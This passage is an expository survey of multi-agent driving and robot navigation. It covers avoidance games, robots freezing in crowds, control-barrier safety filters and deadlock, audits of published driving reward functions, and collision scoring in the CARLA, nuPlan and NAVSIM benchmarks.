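Real drivers can watch each other and adjust as they go. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane and both move to their right. They need 2 metres of sideways separation. As in the late swerve, effort grows with the square of the distance moved, so car i pays rᵢdᵢ² for moving dᵢ metres. Each car also pays k times the square of the shortfall s, where s = 2 − d₁ − d₂. Car i therefore minimises

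rᵢdᵢ² + ks²

Setting the derivative to zero gives rᵢdᵢ = ks. Since ks is the same for both cars, d₁/d₂ = r₂/r₁, and the car with the larger effort weight moves less. With k = 10:

| Effort weights (car 1, car 2) | Car 1 moves (m) | Car 2 moves (m) | Shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1, 4 | 1.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 4, 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, car 1 loses 2.4 points and car 2 loses 0.8. A designer who weights effort heavily, perhaps for passenger comfort, therefore gets a car that leaves most of the avoiding to others. If every designer does this, the cars pass closer together. Different closeness weights have a similar effect, because each car's share of the movement is proportional to its closeness weight divided by its effort weight. If two cars have equal effort weights, the one with the higher closeness weight moves more.

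The cars also leave less room than they would if they planned jointly, because each plans without accounting for how its own movement helps the other. Minimising the sum of their costs would reduce the shortfall in the middle row from 15 centimetres to 8.

Most driving problems are too complicated to solve by hand like this. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical method for games in which each player has its own weighted sum of costs. The method starts from a guess at everyone's strategy and simulates the resulting motion. Near that motion, it approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic, which gives a multi-player version of linear-quadratic control that a computer can solve quickly. It then moves each strategy a small step towards the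 solution of this simpler game and repeats.

In one test, three simulated people had to swap places in a hallway too narrow for all of them to cross at once. Each incurred a penalty for approaching the walls, coming within a metre of someone else, being away from the goal in the final seconds, and turning and accelerating. The researchers ran the method from 500 random starting guesses. Almost all the solutions fell into three groups, and in each group one or more people incurred a slightly higher total penalty to make room. In five outliers, people came within half a metre of each other. Six other runs failed to converge, and the researchers replaced them.

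The weights were the same in every run, so the starting guess determined which vehicle made room. As in the junction problem, two cars that solved the same game from different starting guesses could each compute a plan in which the other yields.

The method solved a junction problem with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second. One car pulled in front of the other, then slowed to let the pedestrian cross. However, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cannot guarantee that the method converges. When it does, it finds an equilibrium of the approximated game, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

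### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

To solve a game, a robot needs some idea of what the other players want. Many robots instead predict where everyone else will go and plan a path around those predictions. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that this approach makes robots freeze in dense crowds, and Trautman develops the argument in his doctoral thesis.

The robot predicts each person's path separately, for example by assuming that they will keep walking at their current velocity. Any error in the estimated velocity causes a position error that grows over time. If the sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the region within two standard deviations of the predicted path is 1.2 metres wide after one second and 6 metres wide after five. A single person can then block a 6-metre corridor. In a crowd, the regions merge much sooner, and the planner finds no path that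 it rates as safe, so the robot stops or takes an essentially arbitrary route.

Better predictions help when the crowd is sparse, but in a dense crowd a robot may find no way through even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Suppose four people walk towards it side by side with 25 centimetres between neighbours, and the robot is 50 centimetres wide. Every gap is too narrow. If the two people in the middle each moved 13 centimetres aside, the robot could pass between them, and people often do this for each other. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot find this route, because the gap opens only when they react to the robot.

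Trautman concludes that any planner without a model of cooperation will freeze if the crowd is dense enough. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise describes a model of joint avoidance as necessary for effective navigation in dense crowds.

Changing the weights is a poor remedy. A lower collision penalty might get the robot moving, but only because the robot would accept the collisions it wrongly expects, and it would then accept real ones too. A timid robot is not necessarily safe either. In one of Trautman's cafeteria trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

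The proposed remedy is to predict everyone's paths together, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, rate a set of paths f₁, f₂ and so on by

∏ᵢ pᵢ(fᵢ) · ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ<ⱼ (1 − α·exp(−dᵢⱼ(t)/2h²))

Here pᵢ(fᵢ) is the likelihood of path fᵢ if agent i ignored everyone else, and dᵢⱼ(t) is the distance between agents i and j at time t. The parameter h controls the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, controls its strength. With α = 1, 2h² = 0.5 and distances in metres, the second factor is 0.98 for two agents 2 metres apart, 0.63 at 0.5 metres and 0 if they are at the same point.

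The robot looks for the most likely set of paths, takes the first step along its own, and repeats the calculation with new observations. The most likely set can include a gap in the middle of the four people walking side by side, because a 13-centimetre sidestep makes each person's path only slightly less likely, while paths that collide get a very low score.

### The risk of relying on others to yield

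A robot that expects other vehicles to cooperate risks a collision if they don't. In the head-on example, car 2 moved only 37 centimetres because it expected car 1 to move 1.48 metres. If car 1's driver is distracted and keeps straight on, the cars have 37 centimetres of separation instead of the 2 metres they need.

The crowd model has the same weakness. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum in which one part penalises agents for leaving their preferred paths and the other penalises them for getting close to each other. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) call an agent's willingness to leave its preferred path *flexibility*. In their model, high flexibility means a low weight on squared deviations, which works much like a low effort weight. A robot that overestimates people's flexibility will leave too much of the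 avoiding to them.

Simulations can hide this error. Trautman and Patel tested a planner that had no collisions among simulated pedestrians, and found it unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of a real crowd. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, for which other researchers had reported no collisions, was also unsafe in 17% of runs. Trautman and Patel attribute the gap to simulated people who give way too readily. The comparison is imperfect because a run can be unsafe without a collision. The real pedestrians were also recorded without the robot present and couldn't react to it, so this test may have had too little cooperation.

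Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes it predicts people's behavior correctly, which they say is presumably untrue. Frequent replanning gives the robot a chance to detect that someone isn't yielding, but this helps only if it still has time to stop. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that their plans may be less conservative than others because they assume everyone wants to avoid a collision.

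### Safety filters

A designer can avoid some of this reliance on weights and goodwill by making safety a constraint. A *safety filter* takes the action that a goal-seeking controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. If û is the proposed action and u is the one the robot takes, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

The function h measures the safety margin and is negative when the robot is unsafe. The function κ increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The constraint therefore lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If some action always satisfies the constraint, h is a *control barrier function*. Engineers usually write h by hand, though some learn it from data.

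Suppose h is the distance between two robots beyond a required minimum, and κ(h) is h per second. With 3 metres to spare, the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 3 m/s. With 1 metre to spare, the limit is 1 m/s, and at the minimum distance they may not get any closer.

The squared deviation resembles the effort term in a driving objective, and the two are identical when the proposed action is zero. But when the controller proposes hard acceleration, the filter keeps as much of it as is safe. The filter also minimises the deviation only at the current instant, whereas the driving objective adds up effort over the whole trip.

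In *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024) minimise a weighted sum of all the robots' squared deviations, subject to a constraint for each obstacle and each pair of neighbouring robots. Each robot computes its own action using information from its neighbours. All the robots run the same scheme, so none has to estimate whether the others will cooperate.

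### How a filter causes deadlock

Two round robots approach each other along a straight line, each with its goal behind the other. Without the constraint, each would drive forwards at 1 m/s. The constraint restricts only their motion along the line between them, so the permitted action closest to this is to keep going straight at a lower speed. With the rule above, they start to slow down when they have 2 metres to spare. Five seconds later, they have just over a centimetre left and have almost stopped.

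At the minimum distance, standing still differs from the desired velocity by 1 m/s, so the squared deviation is 1. Stepping sideways at 0.5 m/s loses the same forward speed and adds a sideways deviation, for a total of 1.25. The filter selects the smaller deviation, so the robots stand still then and at every later instant, even though a brief sidestep would let both reach their goals. This is a *deadlock*, in which agents block each other and none moves although a safe way out exists.

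Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe deadlock as a balance between the controller, which pulls each robot towards its goal, and the constraint, which pushes it away from the other robot with a force proportional to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. They prove that two deadlocked robots are always exactly the minimum distance apart. They also prove that for any positive controller gains, there are deadlocks in which the robots and their goals all lie on one line, so retuning the controller cannot rule out deadlock.

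Weighting one robot more heavily doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a joint filter counts robot 2's deviations four times as heavily as robot 1's, and each robot's desired speed is proportional to its distance from its goal. Robot 1 then backs away while robot 2 advances, and both stop when robot 1 is four times as far from its goal as robot 2 is from its own.

Perfect alignment is unlikely in practice, though. If the robots in the example meet at a minimum distance of 1 metre and are 1 millimetre out of line, each has a small sideways velocity that the filter does not change. The misalignment doubles about every third of a second, and the robots slide past each other in about four seconds. In tests with small wheeled robots, Grover and colleagues found that deadlock occurred only if the robots started perfectly aligned, so the researchers had to start them in an artificial deadlock.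 In simulations, they also found that more robots can get stuck in more ways, with one possible arrangement of active constraints for two deadlocked robots, four arrangements for three robots and 18 for four robots.

Some traps also persist when the robot is not lined up with the obstacle and the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) studies a controller that treats safety as a hard constraint and progress towards the goal as a soft one. In its example, the goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above it. The controller measures distance from the goal by ½(6x² + y²), where x is the sideways error and y the vertical one. A robot that approaches from above stops at the top of the obstacle and returns there if nudged aside. Even a robot that starts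 well to one side, at (4, 4), never reaches the goal.

The weight of 6 on the sideways error is responsible. If the robot moves around the obstacle by a small angle φ from the top, and the sideways weight is λ, the distance measure changes by about

½(2.25λ − 6.75)φ²

The robot returns to the top when λ is above 3, because going around the obstacle initially looks like moving away from the goal. If λ is below 3, the slightest nudge sends it around. Weights can therefore determine whether a robot gets stuck, even without a collision penalty.

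### Ways out of deadlock

The simplest response is to give a stuck robot a small random push. Grover and colleagues object that the push may itself violate the safety distance, and that the controller that caused the deadlock may bring the robots back to it. They propose a three-stage procedure. The robots use the ordinary filter until they detect that they have stopped short of their goals, then rotate around their common centre, keeping exactly the minimum distance apart, until they have swapped places. Finally, they drive to their goals without the filter.

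The proof covers two or three robots. For two robots, it requires goals further apart than the minimum distance and a controller that does not overshoot. Both robots also have to turn in the same direction, so a convention such as passing on the right would serve the same purpose as a priority rule at a junction. A follow-up paper, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022), identifies controller settings, starting positions and goals that always lead to deadlock.

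Other researchers try to prevent the robot from getting stuck. Reis and colleagues rotate the distance measure as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never points straight into it. In their simulations, the robot gets past the obstacle from every starting point they show. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, make a simpler change to the program. It eliminates unwanted resting points away from the safety boundary. The head-on deadlock occurs on the boundary, where the change eliminates only one type of unwanted resting point.

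Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, build priority into the filter. Their robots drive along straight corridors that cross, so they can only speed up or slow down. The objective combines deviation from the desired accelerations with a term that depends on a table of numbers called a *yielding matrix*. For two robots, the entries are q₁₂ and q₂₁. If q₁₂ is larger, the objective favours more acceleration for robot 1 and less for robot 2.

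Ordinary weights on the deviations cannot make either robot yield before the two are in conflict, because the best action is the desired one whenever the safety constraint is inactive, whatever the weights are. The yielding matrix can make one robot hold back earlier. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that deadlock cannot occur if every robot's desired action from rest is to accelerate and one robot has priority over all the others. Under these conditions, at least one robot always moves off, even if all of them have stopped short of the crossing.

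In simulation, two robots started from rest, each 30 metres from the crossing. With q₁₂ = 2 and q₂₁ = 1, robot 1 crossed first, and swapping the values reversed the order. Emphasizing yielding more made robot 2 hold back from the start and lengthened its trip. The method needs a central controller that knows the state of every robot, which is realistic in a warehouse but not on a public road. It also needs an enlarged safety margin because the robots' braking is limited, and a larger penalty for violating the constraint does not raise that limit.

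The priority is a preference, so the crossing order can change. When robot 1 had priority but broke down 10 metres before the crossing, robot 2 went first. If robot 1 breaks down inside the crossing, robot 2 stops at the edge.

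## Hand checks of published reward functions and benchmark scores

The calculation that kept the novice driver parked needs only an objective's coefficients and a rough description of the trip, so anyone can repeat it on a published reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for research on training driving policies by reinforcement learning. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and chose 10 to study closely. Only one of the 10 fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they wrote to the researchers behind the others. They were able to score trips under nine of the 10 rewards; the tenth was for a task in which a collision appeared to be impossible.

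### Crashing against staying parked

Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher score. The table also includes a trip that ends safely at the destination.

| Task the reward was written for | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
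|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through crowds (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing junctions | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, imitation then reinforcement | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, with a set target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
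| Motorway overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The points are comparable only within a row. The first crash score, −2,342, corrects the −516 printed in the paper's appendix. The reward formula gives −2,342, and that value also reproduces the paper's later results for LeTS-Drive.

The seven rewards that favour the crash all give the car points as it drives, and these points soon outweigh the collision penalty. The reward with a set target speed gives up to 1 point every tenth of a second and subtracts 1 point for a crash, so a tenth of a second of good driving makes up for the penalty. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 points for a collision but gives about 5 points every tenth of a second. In the original CARLA reward, each metre of progress earns 1 point, while a totally wrecked car loses 0.00002 points for the damage and another 2 points if it ends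 up completely outside its lane.

In a crash, the car mostly loses the reward for the second half of the trip. That loss is large enough that safe arrival scores higher than the crash in every row, so training on these rewards still favors driving without crashing. The wrong ranking matters when the car cannot arrive safely. In fog so thick that a crash is certain, a car would score higher under the seven rewards by setting off than by waiting for the fog to clear.

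Control effort has little to do with these failures, which come from the size of the goal term. Only three of the nine rewards penalise steering or acceleration directly, and one of those penalises only steering that goes against the current command, such as turning left when told to turn right. Under LeTS-Drive, the acceleration penalty adds up to 1.8 points on a typical successful trip, compared with 29.6 points for time and about 2,326 points for a collision at the average speed. The two rewards that rank the parked car higher are also the only two among the 10 that Knox and colleagues judged free of reward shaping. Nine rewards are too few to prove a rule, but the explanation is simple. If a car loses points for time and gains none until it arrives, it gains nothing by driving part of the way and then crashing.

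The scores depend on assumptions about trip length, speed and time limits. Knox and colleagues list theirs and expect that other choices would not change the qualitative results, but one does for the reward with a motion planner. Most of the parked car's −3,711 points come from a penalty on the gap between its speed and a target speed, which they assume stays at 60 km/h. The agent sets that target itself, raising or lowering it by a fixed percentage at a time. If it can bring the target close to zero, the penalty almost disappears. The parked car then gets 2,700 points over six minutes for keeping its distance from other vehicles and finishes with about 2,290, far more than the 550 for arriving. The same reward can therefore favour reckless or timid behaviour, depending on how low the agent can set the target.

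The racing game also needs a caveat, which Knox and colleagues give themselves, since nobody should judge a video game by road-safety standards.

### From indifference points to kilometres per collision

The two rewards that pass the first test still accept a lot of crashes. If G is the total score for a trip, the crash probability at the indifference point is

p = (G_arrive − G_parked) / (G_arrive − G_crash)

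Knox and colleagues write the same equation in terms of the probability of success, 1 − p. Solving for p gives 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, for the junction reward and 88.6/2,310, or 3.8%, for LeTS-Drive. The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because even a car that is certain to crash scores higher by driving.

A percentage per trip is hard to judge when one trip is 20 metres and another is a kilometre, so Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. For every crash, the car completes (1 − p)/p full trips and half of the one that ends badly. With trips of length L,

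distance per collision = ((1 − p)/p + ½) × L

Under the junction reward, driving and staying parked score equally when the car makes 5.06 successful trips for each crash. Trips are 0.02 km long, so counting the crashed trip as half a trip gives a break-even rate of one collision per 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, which has 40-metre trips, the break-even rate is one collision per 1.02 km. A policy scores higher by driving only if it crashes less often than the break-even rate, and otherwise does better by staying parked.

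For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, about one per 75,000 km, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. This gives a hypothetical drunk teenager roughly one collision per 2,000 km. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, favours driving for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

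The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count, and a 20-metre trip across a junction is more dangerous per metre than an ordinary drive. Both differences make the rewards look worse than they are, though probably not by a factor of 2,000.

Discounting makes less difference. Knox and colleagues leave it out, as is usual when defining the objective of a task with a definite end, although nearly all the papers discount during training. Applying the junction paper's discount factor of 0.99 to each 0.2-second step lowers its indifference point from 16.5% to about 13%.

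The time limit matters more. LeTS-Drive subtracts one point per second, and the parked car loses only 120 points because the calculation stops after two minutes. After about 39 minutes, it would have lost as much as the car that crashed. The reward therefore has the blocked-road problem even though it passed the first test.

### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

LeTS-Drive's reward would need an indifference point of about one crash in 51,000 trips to match even a drunk teenage driver's crash rate. This would require raising the penalty for a collision at average speed from about 2,300 points to 4.5 million.

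Knox and colleagues accept that a learner facing such a penalty can end up staying parked, like the novice in the earlier example. They suggest that designers start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its full value as the policy improves. The second suggestion resembles the rising penalties used to train the ANYmal robot to walk.

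They argue that the task's reward expresses how much risk people will accept, which does not depend on how well the current policy drives. Lowering the crash penalty temporarily is a training aid, and because it ends before training does, the final policy is still trained with the full penalty. Keeping the penalty low throughout changes the task itself to suit the policy being trained.

The reply deals with the novice that stays parked, but it leaves two problems from the single-vehicle theory unsolved. If some crashes are unavoidable, a large enough penalty keeps even an expert parked, and very large penalties also make the training signal noisier. Knox and colleagues leave learning from a reward that passes their checks to future work, so their audit shows that the published penalties were too small, but not that sufficiently large ones would work in practice.

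### The same test on a newer reward

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes one of the rewards mentioned earlier in enough detail to repeat the test. The reward gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

On these terms alone, a parked car scores zero and a driving car averages 25(1 − p) − 10p, where p is the share of trips that end with the car hitting another vehicle. Driving scores higher than parking until p reaches 25/35, or about 71%. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the threshold is 62.5%.

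The other terms make this worse. The car earns 0.7 points for every planning step at its desired speed, plus a small amount for progress. If a planning step lasts 0.1 seconds, like the simulator's steps, that is at least 7 points per second. Driving at the desired speed then offsets the penalty for hitting a vehicle after 1.4 seconds and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian after 2.1 seconds. A parked car earns nothing from either term. Ignoring the progress term, a 30-second trip scores 235 points if the car arrives and 95 if it hits another vehicle halfway. The 71% limit therefore disappears, and even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked, as in the seven older rewards. An indifference point of 1% on this trip would require a collision penalty of about 23,400 points.

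The speed term also gives the policy no incentive to finish the route sooner, apart from discounting. Below the desired speed, the reward per step is proportional to the car's speed. At half the desired speed, the car receives half as much reward per step but takes twice as many steps, so the total for the route is the same.

Li and Okhrin's full method combines this reward with a constraint on a separate measure of risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. They also trained one agent on the driving reward without the constraint and another with the risk measure subtracted from the reward as a penalty. On 75 recorded traffic scenes not used in training, the average risk to other road users was 0.40 with the driving reward alone, 0.16 with the penalty and 0.07 with the full method at its strictest limit. The scores vary widely between scenes, which makes the gap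 between the last two averages less certain.

The agent trained on the driving reward alone also crashed in two of the four scenes that Li and Okhrin describe in detail. In one, it kept its speed on a main road while another car turned right into its path. In the other, it drove straight through a junction as another car turned left across it. It had priority in both scenes, but the agent trained with the full method gave way in both. This fits the hand calculation, though two crashes are not enough to show that the small collision penalty caused them. An agent trained with the constraint but without a technique for replaying rare, risky moments also crashed in the first scene, so the constraint was not sufficient by itself.

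### Have rewards improved since the audit?

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues suggests that many of the same habits persist. It cites a dozen publications that use the same collision penalty regardless of severity, and nine that leave comfort out of the reward. It finds no accepted definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward, and it calls for a framework for validating rewards before training. However, the review also covers older work, and the speed-dependent penalty it presents as an improvement has the same formula as LeTS-Drive's from 2019. The review therefore can't show whether rewards written after 2021 are better than earlier ones.

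Sparse rewards are the main reason designers add the reward terms for speed and distance that produced the wrong rankings. The 2025 review by Delavari and colleagues still lists sparse rewards as a challenge, so designers still have reason to add such terms.

Some newer designs do separate safety from style. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025), a passenger chooses how much the car should value speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The penalties for collisions and leaving the road belong to a core reward whose weight the passenger cannot change, but a strong preference for speed still adds reward that can offset them. The comfort term also includes a constant. If that constant is positive, a stationary car receives it at every step until the run ends after 20 seconds without progress.

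These examples suggest that researchers have improved what surrounds the reward, by adding constraints or fixing some of the weights, more than they have improved the reward itself. Settling the question would require repeating the nine calculations on a recent sample of papers.

### Choosing weights by trial and error

Researchers behind eight of the 10 closely studied papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight described trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

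Trial and error catches the failures that a designer happens to see. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as a reward that a car can collect by circling, and suggest that designers had already removed them this way. But a flaw that never shows up in testing stays in the reward, and the late swerve might be one.

A reward may also work well only under the conditions in which the designer tuned it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the trial ones. Longer training makes a policy better at finding whatever scores well, including any flaw in the reward that the shorter runs missed. Tuning also gives an advantage to the training method the designer used while adjusting the reward, which biases comparisons with other methods.

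They consider two kinds of tuning legitimate. A designer may freely adjust shaping terms that are separate from the task's true reward. A designer may also change the true reward after a policy's behavior reveals a misunderstanding of the task, as long as the change only corrects that misunderstanding.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found evidence of this kind of *reward overfitting*, including in a controlled study that imitated how experts usually design rewards. The experts in that study also tended to make the more basic mistake of scoring each action by how good they judged it to be in each situation, whereas a learning agent maximises the total over the whole run.

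The reward with a set target speed shows how this could go wrong in driving. The car gets up to 1 point per step for driving well and −1 for crashing. A two-minute trip has 1,200 steps and at most one crash, so the driving rewards can total up to 1,200 points, while the crash penalty is only 1 point. A designer who looks only at single steps might think the reward is balanced, and would need to add up the rewards over the whole trip to see the problem.

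Booth and colleagues studied this in a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty rather than in traffic, so their results support the general mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it causes crashes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a modified version of the same world to test a possible remedy. Participants chose the reward that best matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Some also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking agreed with the expert's. This extends the crash-versus-parked test from one pair of trips to the 66 pairs among 12 runs. But the "expert" rankings came from the task's own performance measure, and driving has no agreed measure that could replace the expert.

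Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that a designer can add them without inventing weights. Converting an existing reward this way can show how small its crash penalty is. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, one point in LeTS-Drive, which is one second of travel, is worth about half a cent. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is then about $13 at the system's average speed of 1.35 m/s and about $560 at 10 m/s. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so even if only one in 100 of the faster collisions killed the pedestrian, the expected loss from deaths alone would be $116,000 per collision.

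Expressing rewards in money still requires judgement, since somebody has to decide what a frightening ride or a broken traffic law is worth. But people can argue about those values before training starts, without watching a policy to see whether the numbers work.

### The CARLA driving score

Researchers often use a benchmark's score to decide which finished system drives best. The same trips can therefore be used to test whether a higher score means better driving.

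CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on its type:

P = ∏ⱼ pⱼ^nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces this with

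P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

where the coefficient cⱼ is larger for more serious infractions.

CARLA made the change because teams could raise their scores by stopping before the end of the route. Suppose a car commits four infractions spread evenly along its route, and each has a factor of 0.6. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or 13. If it stops halfway after two infractions, it scores 50 × 0.6², or 18. To compare the new formula, set c to 2/3, which gives the same penalty for a single infraction. The car now scores 27 if it finishes and 21 if it stops halfway. (These coefficients are illustrative, not CARLA's own.)

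Stopping early can still give a higher expected score when the danger lies in one place, although according to CARLA it no longer does. CARLA's claim holds when infractions are spread evenly. Suppose a car has driven 90% of the route perfectly and reaches a difficult junction. It scores 90 if it stops for good, 100 if it continues without a collision, and 60 if it continues and collides. Stopping has the higher expected score when the chance of a collision is above 25%, unless the stop itself counts as an infraction, such as a timeout. Below 25%, entering the junction has the higher expected score, even though a risk close to 25% is very high to accept for the last tenth of a route.

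A car that never leaves its parking space completes none of the route and scores zero. A car that hits another vehicle halfway and stops there scores 30 with the coefficient above, and more than zero with any finite coefficient. The current formula therefore ranks the crash above the parked car, as the seven rewards do. This is partly defensible in a benchmark, because entrants have to attempt the route and a parked car should not win. But it makes the score a poor guide to when a car should refuse to drive, and training a policy directly on the score would reproduce the flaw.

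Route completion has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues point out for progress terms in general. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest both average 50%. The researchers would much prefer the second, as would most passengers.

A driver who brakes and steers violently but commits no infractions gets the full 100 points, because the formula has no term for comfort. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) criticises existing CARLA metrics because they typically measure route completion and leave out the quality of driving. Its first metric added weaving, lane position and speeding to the distance driven. The weaving term captures some unnecessary steering, but a car could still brake hard at every junction without penalty.

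The change of formula also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Surmann and colleagues use the older version, which gives the car with four infractions a score of 13 instead of 27 for the same driving. They also report collision rates, which the change does not affect.

### nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built on recordings of human driving, treat collisions more strictly. nuPlan lets the planner drive a simulated car through a recorded scene. Its score is a product of pass marks and a weighted average:

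S = collision × road area × direction × minimum progress × (5·time to collision + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort)/16

Each term lies between 0 and 1. If the planner is at fault in a collision with a vehicle or person, the first factor is zero, which makes the whole score zero. The minimum-progress factor is zero if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the human driver covered.

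NAVSIM judges a planned path of a few seconds. In its original version, the score is

S = collision × road area × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort)/12

The second version adds pass marks for driving direction and traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and a second comfort term to the average, each with a weight of 2, which raises the total weight to 16.

The table gives scores out of 100. The car is at fault in the crash. The harsh driver fails every comfort test but is otherwise perfect. The parked car could safely have moved.

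| Benchmark | Parked | Crash | Harsh but safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 (c = 2/3) | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| nuPlan | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| NAVSIM, first version | 58 | 0 | 83 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 69 | 0 | 75 |

Only NAVSIM scores the parked car above the crash. Its indifference point is a crash rate of 42% in the first version and 31% in the second. Below that rate, a planner scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Under nuPlan, the parked car and the crash both score zero, so driving scores higher on average if it has any chance of success.

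The benchmarks also differ in how strictly they penalize a car for staying parked. A nuPlan planner that covers just over a fifth of the human's distance passes the minimum for progress and, if it does everything else perfectly, scores about 75, only 12.5 points below the harsh driver. In the second version of NAVSIM, a car that never moves scores only 6 points below one that drives safely but roughly.

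CARLA deducts no points for discomfort, while nuPlan can deduct 12.5 and NAVSIM can deduct 17 in one version and 25 in the other. The comfort terms in nuPlan and NAVSIM are pass-or-fail, unlike the squared acceleration in a typical driving objective. Once a planner has exceeded the limit in a scene, braking harder doesn't reduce its comfort score any further.

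## Experiments that vary the collision penalty in multi-robot simulators

To find out whether training produces the behaviour that a hand check predicts, researchers have to train the same kind of policy under several collision penalties and count the results. Two 2025 studies from one group at MIT did this with small teams of simulated robots. Each study also proposes a training method meant to spare the designer from choosing a penalty. Zhang and colleagues propose Def-MARL, and *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) proposes DGPPO.

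### Three robots with a shared cost

In most of the tests, three round robots move around a small arena with obstacles. Each robot is 0.1 units wide and senses its surroundings up to 0.5 units away. A run lasts 128 steps of 0.03 seconds, or just under four seconds. All the robots use the same policy. They also share a single cost, whereas each car in the junction game minimised its own, so no robot gains by making another give way.

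The tasks differ mainly in their goals. In TARGET, each robot has its own goal. In SPREAD, the robots have to cover a set of goals, with no goal assigned to a particular robot. In LINE, they space themselves evenly between two landmarks. In CORRIDOR, they pass through a gap too narrow for two robots side by side and then cover three goals on the far side.

The researchers trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested each policy from 32 starting positions. They plotted the average cost against the *safety rate*, the share of robots that never violate the safety condition during a run. With three robots per run, this gives 288 robots for each method on each task, so a safety rate of 98.6% means four of them violated the condition. The plotted cost leaves out the collision penalty, so a heavier penalty raises it only by changing how the robots move.

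For TARGET, and for a DGPPO task called BICYCLE, the cost of one step is

ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ (0.01·dᵢ + 0.001·mᵢ + 0.0001·‖uᵢ‖²)

Here N is the number of robots, dᵢ is robot i's distance from its goal, and uᵢ is its control input. The marker mᵢ is 1 while the robot is more than 0.01 units from its goal and 0 once it is closer. The first two terms make up the goal term, and the third measures control effort.

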